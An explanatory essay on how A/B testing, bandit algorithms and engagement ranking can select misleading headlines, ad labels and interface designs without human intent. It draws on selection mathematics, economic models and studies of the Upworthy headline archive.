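# Misleading content found by A/B testing and engagement optimization without human intent

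## How a test can choose misleading content that nobody intended

An A/B test shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups of users and compares a measured result. Publishers test headlines this way, shops test checkout screens, and software companies test changes to their products. They usually keep whichever version, or variant, scores best. The score generally counts something users do, such as clicking, buying, signing up or watching to the end. People sometimes do these things because they have misunderstood what they are seeing. A misleading variant can therefore win the test and be shown to millions of people, although nobody intended to mislead them.

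### One test from draft to rollout

*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A team wanted to let advertisers add extra links to an ad, each leading to a particular part of the advertiser's site. The team built the new layout (the treatment) and kept the old one (the control). Software randomly assigned each user to one of the two layouts, showed them that layout on every visit, and logged what they did. With enough users, random assignment leaves the layout as the only systematic difference between the groups.

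A test of this kind normally starts on a small share of users, in case the new version is badly broken, and then widens to an even split. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend thousands of users and at least a full week, since behaviour on weekends differs from behaviour on weekdays. At the end an analyst averages the chosen metric in each group and subtracts:

effect of B = average under B − average under A

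The analyst reports this figure with a confidence interval, a range that shows how precisely the test measured the effect. If the effect is positive and too large to attribute to chance, the organization usually shows B to everyone.

Bing's team counted a feature as a success if it raised revenue per user without harming key measures of how people used the site. Those measures were guardrail metrics, which must not get worse if a variant is to be adopted. At first, the feature did not meet this standard. It raised revenue, but the user measures fell and pages loaded more slowly, probably because the links took up vertical space. Bing then made up for the space by showing fewer ads per search, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

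Few organizations can measure their ultimate goals in the two weeks or so that a test lasts, so they use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A proxy can improve while the product gets worse. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that people need more queries to find an answer on a worse search engine, so a team that counted queries would see its market share rise. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*, similarly warn that a site judged on revenue alone could end up covered in ads.

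Organizations have a good reason to trust test results over their own opinions. At Microsoft, according to Kohavi and Longbotham, only a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, and at Google only about a tenth of experiments led to a business change. A team that has guessed wrong so often learns to defer to the results, which makes it easy to adopt a winning version that nobody on the team can explain.

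### Bandits and recommender systems

In an ordinary A/B test, a person reads the result and decides. Some software makes this choice continuously. One kind is the bandit algorithm, which keeps testing variants and, as results arrive, sends more traffic to those that score best. *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020) contrasts this with an A/B test, which splits traffic evenly until the sample is large enough. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site where the program picks a headline for each arriving reader and records a 1 for a click and a 0 for no click. The program gets no information about the headlines it did not show, so it has to keep trying the others occasionally.

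A very simple bandit might show 90% of readers the leading headline and pick one at random for each of the rest. Suppose an accurate headline has a click-through rate (CTR, the share of readers who click) of 4% and an exaggerated one has a CTR of 6%. After several thousand readers, the exaggerated headline will almost certainly lead, and the bandit will then show it to about 95% of readers without needing an editor's approval.

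The other is the recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. It typically scores many posts or videos by how likely that user is to click, watch or react, puts the highest-scoring ones first, and uses the user's response to adjust later predictions. Bandits and recommenders are both used for engagement optimization, which means choosing or ranking content by how much users click, watch, react or return.

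Large platforms use these methods together. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a video's creator can enter up to three titles and preview images, and the version with the highest watch time is then shown to all viewers. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reports that a test runs for up to two weeks and that a clear winner automatically becomes the default, though the creator can override it. YouTube's *Test & compare thumbnails* adds that tools which optimize for click-through rate alone may find a different winner, and that videos with high overall engagement appear more often. Selecting for watch time discourages some clickbait, meaning headlines that win clicks by withholding, exaggerating or misstating what the content delivers, because disappointed viewers leave early, but a false title can still win if it keeps people watching.

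### The "Sponsored" label

Search engines mark paid results with a small label such as "Sponsored". In *Dark Patterns*, Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020) consider a company that tests a smaller label. Fewer people would notice that the result was an ad, so the click-through rate in the test would rise. A designer might have proposed the change only to tidy the page. They argue more generally that a design process fixed on A/B tests can produce dark patterns "even if that's not the intent". A dark pattern is an interface that uses deception, obstruction or pressure to lead users into choices they would not otherwise make.

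Narayanan and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical, though they note that Google made and then withdrew a similar change. *Advertising Disclosures* (Edelman and Gilchrist, 2012) reports an experiment on the mechanism. People researched buying an inflatable mattress and treatments for leukaemia in a browser window that secretly changed the ad labels on real search pages. Those who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". They also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked, which suggests that the clearer label informed them rather than just deterring them.

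The result is weaker than those percentages suggest. Only 449 participants remained after exclusions, and the effect was statistically significant only in the shopping task. The percentages are also adjusted for age, education, income and other traits. The raw averages differ by about 18% and 4%.

By contrast, a much larger field experiment found no evidence that typical ad labels fool people. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, varied the ad labels that 265,975 users saw on Zomato, a restaurant-search app. Some users saw ads with no label, some with a typical label, and some with a label highlighted in bold yellow. If typical labels had been fooling people, the highlight should have changed how often they phoned the advertised restaurants, but it made no detectable difference. Most of the extra calls that advertising produced came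 from people who saw the ad, kept searching, and later reached the restaurant through its ordinary listing.

One experiment measured clicks, which take an instant, while the other measured calls to restaurants, which come after more searching, when a user has had time to correct a mistake. Sahni and Nair warn against applying their result to settings where ads are less relevant or worse labelled. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reported from its own study that clearer disclosures can make people much more likely to recognize search ads as ads. So a rise in ad clicks after a label shrinks is a reason to check what users believed, but not proof that they were misled.

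### What counts as misleading

Here, content is misleading if it tends to give the people who see it a false belief about something that bears on their choice, whatever its author intended. This includes true words that create a false impression, and content that gives people false beliefs about what they have just done. In *Deception by Design*, Willis (2020) similarly proposes looking at whether customers in consumer transactions held false beliefs about facts material to the deal, including the false belief that they had not made a deal.

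Much content that critics dislike falls outside this definition. An accurate headline reporting that a flood killed twelve people is negative but not misleading. An angry opinion piece may be unfair without creating a false belief about any fact. Engagement optimization may well favour negative or emotional material, but a study's measure of negativity is not a measure of deception. Clickbait can be misleading or merely incomplete. The headline "You will not guess who resigned today" withholds a name, but readers know that something is missing. If the headline implied that a president had resigned when it was a minor official, readers clicked under a false belief.

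Dark patterns need the same sorting. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, reviewed the research and found that the term covers a set of related concerns and definitions rather than a single one. A cancellation process with six screens may obstruct people who understand exactly what is happening. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, discusses a borderline case in which Instagram repeatedly asked users to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK". The wording was accurate, but a user who keeps getting the request and can't refuse it permanently might be misled into thinking that the app requires notifications. Willis leaves manipulation without deception out of her analysis because society has not agreed where fair persuasion ends. That is a sensible reason for a narrower definition, but the practices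 she excludes may still be harmful.

### Where intent may lie

Misleading content can be intended at one stage of the process and unintended at another. The person who wrote the variant sometimes means to mislead. Narayanan and colleagues describe shops that display a fake countdown on a deal and use tests to find the length that makes buyers hurry without panicking. Somebody decided to fake the deadline, and the test only set the countdown's length. But a designer who shrinks a label to make a page cleaner does not intend to mislead, and neither does a copywriter who drafts ten headlines in a few minutes and does not notice that one of them implies something false.

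A simple test or bandit picks the winner from total clicks and has no information about what readers believed. Such selection is blind, meaning that it keeps variants by their score alone and no part of the process represents why they score well. Willis argues that a business can now deceive customers through such systems without any human intending it. She also holds that algorithms optimized only for profit will inevitably deceive when deception is profitable. That is a strong claim, because a misleading variant must first be among the candidates and then outscore the honest ones. Not every automatic procedure is blind. A model trained on click data might learn to represent what readers will misunderstand, so blindness has to be established case by case.

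Organizations that keep a winning variant differ in how much they know about why it won. Dickinson warns that a designer who does not understand why a version performs well may adopt a "successful" but deceptive one. Perhaps nobody examined the winner, or somebody did and missed the problem. In other cases, the company could easily have found out but preferred not to ask. If an analyst explained that the extra clicks were mistakes and a manager kept the design anyway, the organization chose to mislead, even if nobody meant the variant to mislead when it was created.

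Every case in the sections that follow therefore calls for a judgement on all three: the writer, the procedure and the organization.

### Clicks as votes

Part of the appeal of A/B testing is that it lets users overrule the opinions of the people who build the product, by treating each click or purchase as a vote. These votes show which variant users prefer only to the extent that clicks and purchases reflect what users want. Dickinson gives an extreme example, a screen that asks people whether they want to join a marketing list. Swapping the positions of "yes" and "no" may raise sign-ups because people press the button where they expect "no" to be. The test counts those sign-ups the same as sign-ups from people who wanted the emails.

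This is approval gaming, which means scoring well with the people who judge an output without being better for them. Despite the name, it doesn't require anyone to have a plan. In an A/B test, users judge the variants by clicking, and a variant can win by causing them to make a mistake.

Guardrail metrics help to the extent that deceived users later behave differently. Narayanan and colleagues recommend tracking at least one long-term measure, such as user retention, and concede that trust is hard to observe. A user who discovers an accidental sign-up may leave, but one who never learns that the top search result was an ad has nothing to react to and looks satisfied in the data. A company has to find out what people believed to catch that kind of error, which is why Dickinson advises testers to supplement click counts with interviews or eye tracking.

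### The kinds of evidence

Companies' own tests would be the most direct evidence, but companies mostly keep them private. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz write that dark patterns are "presumably" spreading because firms' secret tests have shown them to be profitable. That explanation is reasonable but unconfirmed, and researchers have had to rely on several kinds of less direct evidence.

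Mathematical theory can show under what conditions selection by score favours misleading variants, but not how often those conditions hold. Archives of real headline tests show which headlines won with readers, though someone must judge separately which ones misled. Experiments on dark patterns can show that a deceptive screen causes more people to accept an offer, but because researchers built those screens to deceive, the results don't show how such designs arise in companies. Surveys of websites can count suspect designs without showing where they came from.

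Experiments that train language models on clicks or sales address the question of intent more directly, because the researchers control the instructions and the reward and can check whether deception appears when nobody asked for it. However, their audiences are often simulated. Studies of live advertising and recommender systems involve real users on a large scale, but outsiders can rarely separate the effect of the optimization from everything else on the platform. Company documents and court records are the best source on who knew what and when. They come mostly from leaks, lawsuits and public failures, so they are of little use for estimating how common the problem is among companies that never had to disclose their records.

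## Why selection by score favours misleading variants

A test that selects variants by clicks favours misleading ones if misleading people tends to raise clicks. How strongly it favours them depends on how closely misleadingness correlates with the score, how many variants compete, and whether the next round's variants are modelled on the winners. Fairly simple mathematics gives the size of each effect.

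### The winner among n variants

Suppose a publisher writes n headlines for an article and tests them all. Each headline has a score, such as its click-through rate, and a degree of misleadingness, which a panel of careful readers could rate. Both are easier to compare in standard deviations from the average headline, a standard deviation being the typical distance from the average. A headline at 0 is then ordinary, and one at +1 is more misleading than most. Let r be the correlation between misleadingness and score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the two have no straight-line relationship. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, meaning that each follows the familiar bell curve and that any link between them is a straight line with random scatter. Each headline's misleadingness then has two parts:

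misleadingness = r × score + remainder

The remainder averages zero and is independent of the score. The test picks the highest score and ignores the remainder, so the winner's remainder is still zero on average. This leaves

expected misleadingness of the winner = r × expected highest score among n

The expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve has no simple formula, but the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values up to n = 200. The results below use those values with r = 0.3.

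| Variants tested | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected misleadingness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

With a correlation of 0.3, differences in misleadingness would account for only 9% of the variation in scores, and an editor looking through past results might not notice the pattern. Yet the average winner of a 25-way test would be more misleading than about 72% of the drafts. Each extra variant adds less, so going from 25 variants to 100 raises the average winner's misleadingness only from 0.59 to 0.75 standard deviations above the mean.

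These figures are averages, and in roughly a quarter of 25-way tests the winner would still be less misleading than the average draft. One test is therefore weak evidence of the effect, but a publisher that runs thousands will shift its output by about the average amount. The calculation does not depend on what the writers or editors intended. If r is −0.3, the same test favours honest headlines just as strongly. Determining the sign and size of r requires data, and archives of real tests, such as those of the news site Upworthy, are one possible source.

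The bell-curve assumption also matters. A score is a proxy for the true goal and can be written as that goal plus a discrepancy, which may include misleadingness. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), if the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal falls towards zero among the very highest scorers, but the goal itself may keep rising. A winning headline could then be both more misleading and more useful than the average draft.

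Selection is more dangerous when extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal are common, as they might be if most drafts are accurate and a few make outrageous claims. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that such discrepancies can make the measure negatively correlated with the goal, so that raising the measure does harm. Even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal is then unsafe for selecting less than the top 14% of options. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995.

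### The Price equation

The same idea has a more general form in evolutionary biology. George Price, who came to the subject after working in chemistry, journalism and computing, derived an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one population to the next. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this common form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For headlines, z is how misleading a variant is, and w is its fitness, meaning how much of the next pool of headlines derives from it. The bar marks an average, so w̄ is average fitness and Δz̄ is the change in the pool's average misleadingness.

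Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and misleadingness, represents selection. It is positive if more misleading variants tend to leave more copies. E(w Δz) represents transmission. Δz is the change in misleadingness from a variant to its copies, and the term averages this change across the pool, giving more weight to variants with more copies. The term is negative if editors tone down a winning headline when they reuse its formula, and positive if writers who imitate the formula make it more misleading.

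The best-of-n calculation is the special case in which only the winner is copied, and copied exactly. The transmission term is then zero, and the covariance term equals the winner's misleadingness minus the pool's average. With the scaling used above, the expected value of this difference is r times the expected highest score.

*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the equation covers learning and culture as well as genetics. Some biologists criticise it as empty, comparing it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team, which is always true but no help. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) replies that the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict what will happen. It should be used the same way here, to separate the effect of choosing winners from the effect of rewriting them. It cannot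 show that any real test favours misleading headlines. Frank also concedes that the equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds, which requires further assumptions about how variants compete.

### How a small advantage accumulates

Suppose 10% of a large pool of headlines mislead. A site draws four at random and tests them. Each has a chance of winning in proportion to its weight, and a misleading headline has twice the weight of an honest one. If k of the four mislead, their combined weight is 2k and that of the honest ones is 4 − k, so a misleading headline wins with probability 2k/(4 + k). The binomial formula gives the chance of drawing each value of k, and the share of tests that a misleading headline wins is

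Σ C(4, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(4−k) × 2k/(4 + k), summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k headlines from four.

| Misleading headlines among the four | Chance of drawing them | Chance that one then wins | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2916 | 2/5 | 0.1166 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | 4/6 | 0.0324 |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 6/7 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

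The products add up to 0.152. Misleading headlines make up 10% of the entries and about 15% of the winners.

Suppose the site's writers study the winners and produce a new pool with the same share of misleading headlines. The same calculation, starting from 15.2%, gives about 23%. Another round gives about 32%, and after five rounds misleading headlines are the majority. Nobody has decided to mislead more. The writers copy what worked, and each test adds a small bias to the bias from earlier tests.

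Copying is exact here, so the whole increase comes from the covariance term of the Price equation. Editors could cancel the selection through the transmission term by correcting misleading winners before anyone copied them. To keep the misleading share at 10%, they would have to catch and correct about a third of those winners in every round, even though their own test results favoured the misleading versions.

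The example also assumes that readers keep responding the same way. If people learn to distrust a formula as it spreads, its weight falls and the growth slows or reverses.

### What limits the effect

Gardner shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on that trait, which is the average change in fitness for each extra unit of the trait. If either is zero, selection has no effect on the trait. If no variant misleads, misleadingness has no variance, and a test cannot pick a misleading variant however hard it optimizes. Reviewing the candidates before a test can therefore work even when nobody changes the metric.

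The slope depends on what the metric counts. In the bandit example, the exaggerated headline has a CTR of 6% and the accurate one 4%. Suppose half of those who click the exaggerated headline leave at once in disappointment, compared with a tenth for the accurate one. A metric that counts only the readers who stay gives 3.0% to the exaggerated headline and 3.6% to the accurate one, so the accurate one wins. Penalizing disappointment in this way can reverse the sign of r, but only for deceptions that readers discover in time to react.

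Noise weakens selection as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study of language-model training, describes the simplest case, in which a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, so the true reward is lower than the proxy suggests. Noise likewise weakens selection for misleadingness in a small headline test. If 1,000 readers see each headline and about 4% click, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.6 percentage points. If the true rates of the headlines differ by about that much, half the variance in the scores is noise. A correlation of 0.3 between misleadingness and the true click rate then falls to 0.21 for the measured rate, and the winner of a 25-way test averages 0.42 standard deviations above the mean in misleadingness instead of 0.59. With ten times as many readers,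 the correlation recovers to about 0.29. A platform with heavy traffic therefore selects whatever raises clicks, including deception, more reliably than a small site does.

Each test can also contribute only a limited amount of information. Choosing one of n variants carries at most log2(n) bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. That is 2 bits for a four-way test and about 4.6 for a 25-way test. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a tighter bound using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The distribution of winners differs from the original pool by at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.9 bits for four variants and 3.3 for 25. Even this bound can be far too high. In an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*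 (2024), the pool contains only two equally common kinds of variant, and the true divergence never exceeds one bit for any n. Once the better kind almost always wins, extra candidates change almost nothing.

A single test can favour some variants over others that people or programs have already written, but it cannot create an elaborate deception. If one draft in a million contained a particular trick, about four in a million four-way tests would include it. Finding something that rare takes about 20 bits of information. Ten rounds of four-way tests, at two bits each, could supply them in principle, but only if every intermediate version also beat its rivals. If a complicated deception appears after a few tests, most of it must have come from the people or programs that wrote the variants.

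### Users whose behaviour conflicts with their preferences

The calculations so far assume a link between misleadingness and score. Two economic models help explain why people's behaviour can raise a score and still be bad for them.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users better off but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to visit and wants to leave once the visit stops being worthwhile. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The model treats the considered side's preferences as the user's real ones.

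Four quantities describe the content. The average value of an item to the considered side is v, and W is what the user could gain by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, which the authors call moreishness, an item holds the user regardless. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

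In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those they watched only because they could not stop. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether.

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, the user watches 5 items on average and gains 2.5. Suppose the platform tests a change that lengthens the average session from 5 items to 6. If the new content holds the user's considered interest for longer, with q rising to 0.83, the user gains 3. If it is only harder to stop watching, with p rising to 0.5, the user gains 1.5. The A/B test shows the same increase in session length in both cases.

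If the platform can change only p, it will keep finding changes that raise engagement until sessions reach 7.5 items and the user's net benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit abruptly, after a long run of good test results.

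They also show when maximizing engagement can conflict with serving users. If the most engaging content is not the best for users, then either it is more moreish, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result available. A platform could find out which case applies by surveying users after their sessions to see whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length.

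The model describes temptation rather than deception. Its users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth on average, so they quit as soon as the benefit drops below zero. Misled users might not quit, because they would overestimate the value of the next visit. In that respect, the model may understate how far a test could push users when its winning variant works by deceiving them.

### Creators who compete with clickbait and quality

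In the second model, the content itself changes in response to the metric. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies a game between two or more creators. Each makes one item and chooses how much quality and how much gaming, meaning tricks such as clickbait titles, to put into it. Both raise engagement. Tricks take less effort for the same gain, but they make users worse off, whereas quality makes them better off. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would still accept. Creators want to be shown but prefer to spend less effort. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy.

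If all users are alike and adding clickbait takes money or effort, items with more clickbait are at least as good as items with less, because a creator who adds clickbait must also add enough quality to keep users from leaving. Good articles therefore have clickbait headlines too, and readers cannot avoid clickbait by choosing better articles.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey responses from 1,730 Twitter users, using a tweet's anger as a measure of gaming and its likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and practically zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. This is weak support, and since likes are themselves a form of engagement, the correlation may mean only that angry tweets attract likes.

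In the model, if users are alike and would get some benefit even from content made with no effort, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than recommending items at random. For example, when tricks are free, creators under engagement ranking add them until users are barely willing to stay, so the users' benefit falls to zero. Under random recommendation, creators have no reason to make an effort of any kind, and users keep the small benefit of plain content. However, with two types of user who differ in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking leaves users better off than random recommendation in some cases.

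Making tricks harder to use does not always help. In the linear version of the model with identical users, it lowers the average quality that users consume, because creators still need the tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. The paper infers that publishing a ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, might improve quality. That conclusion depends heavily on users being able to recognize tricks and leave.

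The model assumes that users see each item accurately before choosing it, so nobody in the model is fooled. The authors acknowledge that this is a simplification. Creators in the model have to pair tricks with quality because users would otherwise leave. That pressure would weaken if a false headline hid an article's poor quality until after the click and the platform counted the click.

The creators here also know what they are doing, unlike the writers in the accumulation example, who only copy what won. Both processes can fill a platform with clickbait, and the content might look the same to an outsider.

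### Whether clicks reveal what users want

Defenders of click metrics can make a serious case from what economists call revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they want. They can argue that readers who have clicked on exaggerated headlines every week for years know what they will get, and perhaps enjoy it as people enjoy tabloids. A panel may rate content as misleading only because it dislikes it. Surveys are hardly a better guide, since people can say they prefer long articles about tax policy without reading them. And if users don't decide what to show, editors and engineers will, although most of their ideas fail when companies test them.

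Much of the case for treating engagement as a guide to what people want survives the objection that people engage out of temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes, rather than proves, that the considered self is the real one. A person who watches an hour of cooking videos and later regrets it did want something at the time, and it is not obvious that the regret should count for more. Their results also show that engagement is a good guide under some conditions.

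The argument that clicks reveal what people want is much weaker when the content is deceptive, because a choice reveals a preference only among the options as the chooser understood them. Someone who clicks on a headline that falsely implies a president's resignation has shown an interest in that news, not in an article about a minor official. With accurate information, the same person with the same tastes would have chosen differently. This objection does not depend on ranking a person's impulsive and considered preferences, or on judging what people ought to read.

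That claim can be tested by giving some users the missing information and seeing whether they behave differently. Sahni and Nair did roughly this when they highlighted the ad labels in a restaurant app. Calls to restaurants did not change, so the defender of revealed preference was right in that setting.

The argument from experience holds where the same people return often and can tell when a headline has misled them. It does not apply to one-off purchases or to ads that users never recognize as ads. Even regular readers may take months to stop trusting a site, and the winner of a two-week test is chosen long before then.

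## What thousands of headline tests show

Only data from real tests can show how strongly clicks favour misleading headlines. The largest public record of such tests comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to bring "stuff that matters" to large audiences. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains every A/B test the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015, a total of 32,487 tests of 150,817 "packages", each a headline with an image and sometimes a line of text. Upworthy showed these packages about 538 million times and got 8.2 million clicks. By the end of 2013 commentators were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world, and many other publishers later adopted similar headlines.

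### How Upworthy chose a headline

Upworthy's writers looked online for material that they thought could be more popular with better promotion, and wrote new articles around it. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and only the most promising went into a test. The software picked one package at random for each browser session, showed it as a link on other Upworthy pages, and counted the clicks. The link was sometimes so far down the page that people never saw it, which lowered the click-through rate of every package in the test alike.

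Editors followed the running totals on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then published one of the packages across the site, sometimes not the best performer, or wrote new ones and tested again. The dashboard's "significance" figure compared a package with those from earlier tests, so editors could not use it to judge whether a difference within the current test could be due to chance.

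The archive's image files have not survived, so researchers compare headlines that ran with the same image or with no image. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, counted 17,681 tests that varied only the headline, with an average of 4.37 headlines each. Clicks therefore usually determined the winner among about four headlines. Editors made the larger cut, from 25 drafts to about four, on their own judgement before any reader had seen a headline.

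In *Author Correction* (2024), the archive's creators warned that 7,004 of its tests, all from between June 2013 and January 2014, were probably not properly randomized. A cache, which stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic, seems to have shown everyone the same package for a while before switching to the next. Matias (2024) reports that the research teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without these tests, and that none of the findings changed materially.

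### Two headlines for one article

Sudhir (2026), a Yale marketing professor who uses the archive to train language models, gives an example of how much wording can matter in the talk *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*. Upworthy tested two headlines for an article about the death penalty. "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" got 19 clicks from 3,017 showings, a click-through rate of 0.63%. The other headline gave the execution of innocent people as reason enough to end the death penalty, and finished with "But This?" It got 26 clicks from 2,974 showings, or 0.87%.

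Both headlines were for the same article, and the second had a 38% higher CTR. The first states the surprising figure, while the second makes people click to find out what "This" is. But the difference was only seven clicks. If the headlines had been equally attractive, chance would have produced a gap at least this large in about 27% of such tests. An editor who published the second headline on this evidence might have been responding to random variation.

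Other gaps are so large that chance would almost never produce them. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a headline offering a cartoon to reassure people who are afraid of gay people got 120 clicks from 4,155 showings, or 2.9%. The alternative, "Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother, There's A Bigger Chance You're Gay", got 41 from 4,080, or 1.0%. The choice of headline nearly tripled the click rate.

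### Which words won clicks

Individual tests differ in too many ways to show which features of a headline matter, so researchers have looked for patterns across thousands of them. Robertson and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they had access to the main data, which covered 22,743 tests, about 105,000 headline variations, 5.7 million clicks and more than 370 million showings. They used a standard word list to count negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful" and positive words such as "love" and "beautiful". In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

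These are relative changes. The average CTR was 1.39%, so one more negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 showings. A typical package received roughly 3,100 showings, and at that sample size chance moves the measured CTR by six or seven times as much. No editor could have noticed the effect in a single test, but over thousands of tests it would have pushed the site's headlines steadily toward more negative wording.

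The best-of-n formula can estimate how much more negative the tests made headlines, if r now stands for the correlation between CTR and negativity instead of misleadingness. Robertson and colleagues found that a headline one standard deviation more negative had about 1.5% better odds of a click. In the three four-way tests they print as examples, the standard deviation of the CTRs was about 20% of their average. Dividing 1.5 by 20 gives a correlation of roughly 0.075. The average winner of a four-way test would then be only 0.08 standard deviations more negative than the average draft, compared with 0.31 if r were 0.3. Negative wording clearly affected clicks on Upworthy, but other factors mostly determined which headline won.

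The effect of negative language depended partly on its target. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines for negative language and for language that brings group identities to mind. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, identity language alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%, close to the sum. Negativity about out-groups, meaning groups other than one's own, raised it by 14.1%, but negativity about in-groups raised it by only 1.6%. Rasmussen and colleagues conclude that publishers have an incentive to disparage out-groups, which may increase hostility between groups. Such hostility would be harmful even if every headline were accurate.

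Smaller features of wording also affect clicks. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, by Gligorić and colleagues, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines. Longer headlines got more clicks, as did those with words like "I", "she" and "they", while those with "we" got fewer. *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) tested cues that earlier research or industry advice had recommended. The cues did affect clicks, but not always in the direction the research or advice suggested.

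An early draft of that paper, Banerjee and Urminsky (2021), gives some details, but it used a smaller, exploratory part of the archive, and they warned that the final results were likely to differ. In the draft, emotionally intense language and words such as "this" or "he" that point to something the headline doesn't explain both helped. Positive emotion and addressing the reader directly both hurt. Headlines that asked a question or promised to teach something also did worse, contrary to what earlier research implied.

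The Upworthy result describes one site's audience and shouldn't be generalized to all news readers. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* provides stronger evidence about negativity in general because it covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms. It finds no average effect of negative language, but large differences between platforms. It also reports five experiments with 8,369 participants. People who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, whereas people who wanted enjoyment sometimes found negative headlines more appealing. The same testing procedure could therefore make headlines gloomier on one site and more restrained on another.

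### Clickbait that loses

Upworthy was best known for "curiosity gap" headlines, which leave something out to make people click. One of its founders' first successes was a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". They changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues (2021), in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*, point out that clickbait in the sense of a sensational or teasing style may lose, and may even annoy people, despite successes like this one. People easily confuse that sense with another, in which clickbait is whatever gets the most clicks and so wins by definition.

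The evidence on curiosity headlines is mixed. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) list nine earlier results from experiments that compared them with plain summaries. Curiosity headlines did worse in three, better in two, and showed no clear difference in the other four. They suspected that the effect depends on how much a headline gives away. To test this, they scored Upworthy headlines for concreteness, using ratings of individual words on a scale from 0 to 5, where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62.

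Across 8,977 tests, headlines of intermediate concreteness performed best. Greater concreteness increased clicks in tests whose headlines were vague on average (8.7% of tests) and reduced them in tests whose headlines were concrete on average (50.9%), with no significant effect in between. The differences were moderate. In tests with the most concrete headlines, the predicted click-through rate was 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one.

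So in about half of Upworthy's tests, readers clicked more on headlines that withheld more information, but only up to a point. Repeated testing would not have driven the headlines towards saying nothing at all. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias caution that Upworthy's visitors may have liked vague headlines more than most readers do, so the most effective headlines on another site might be more concrete.

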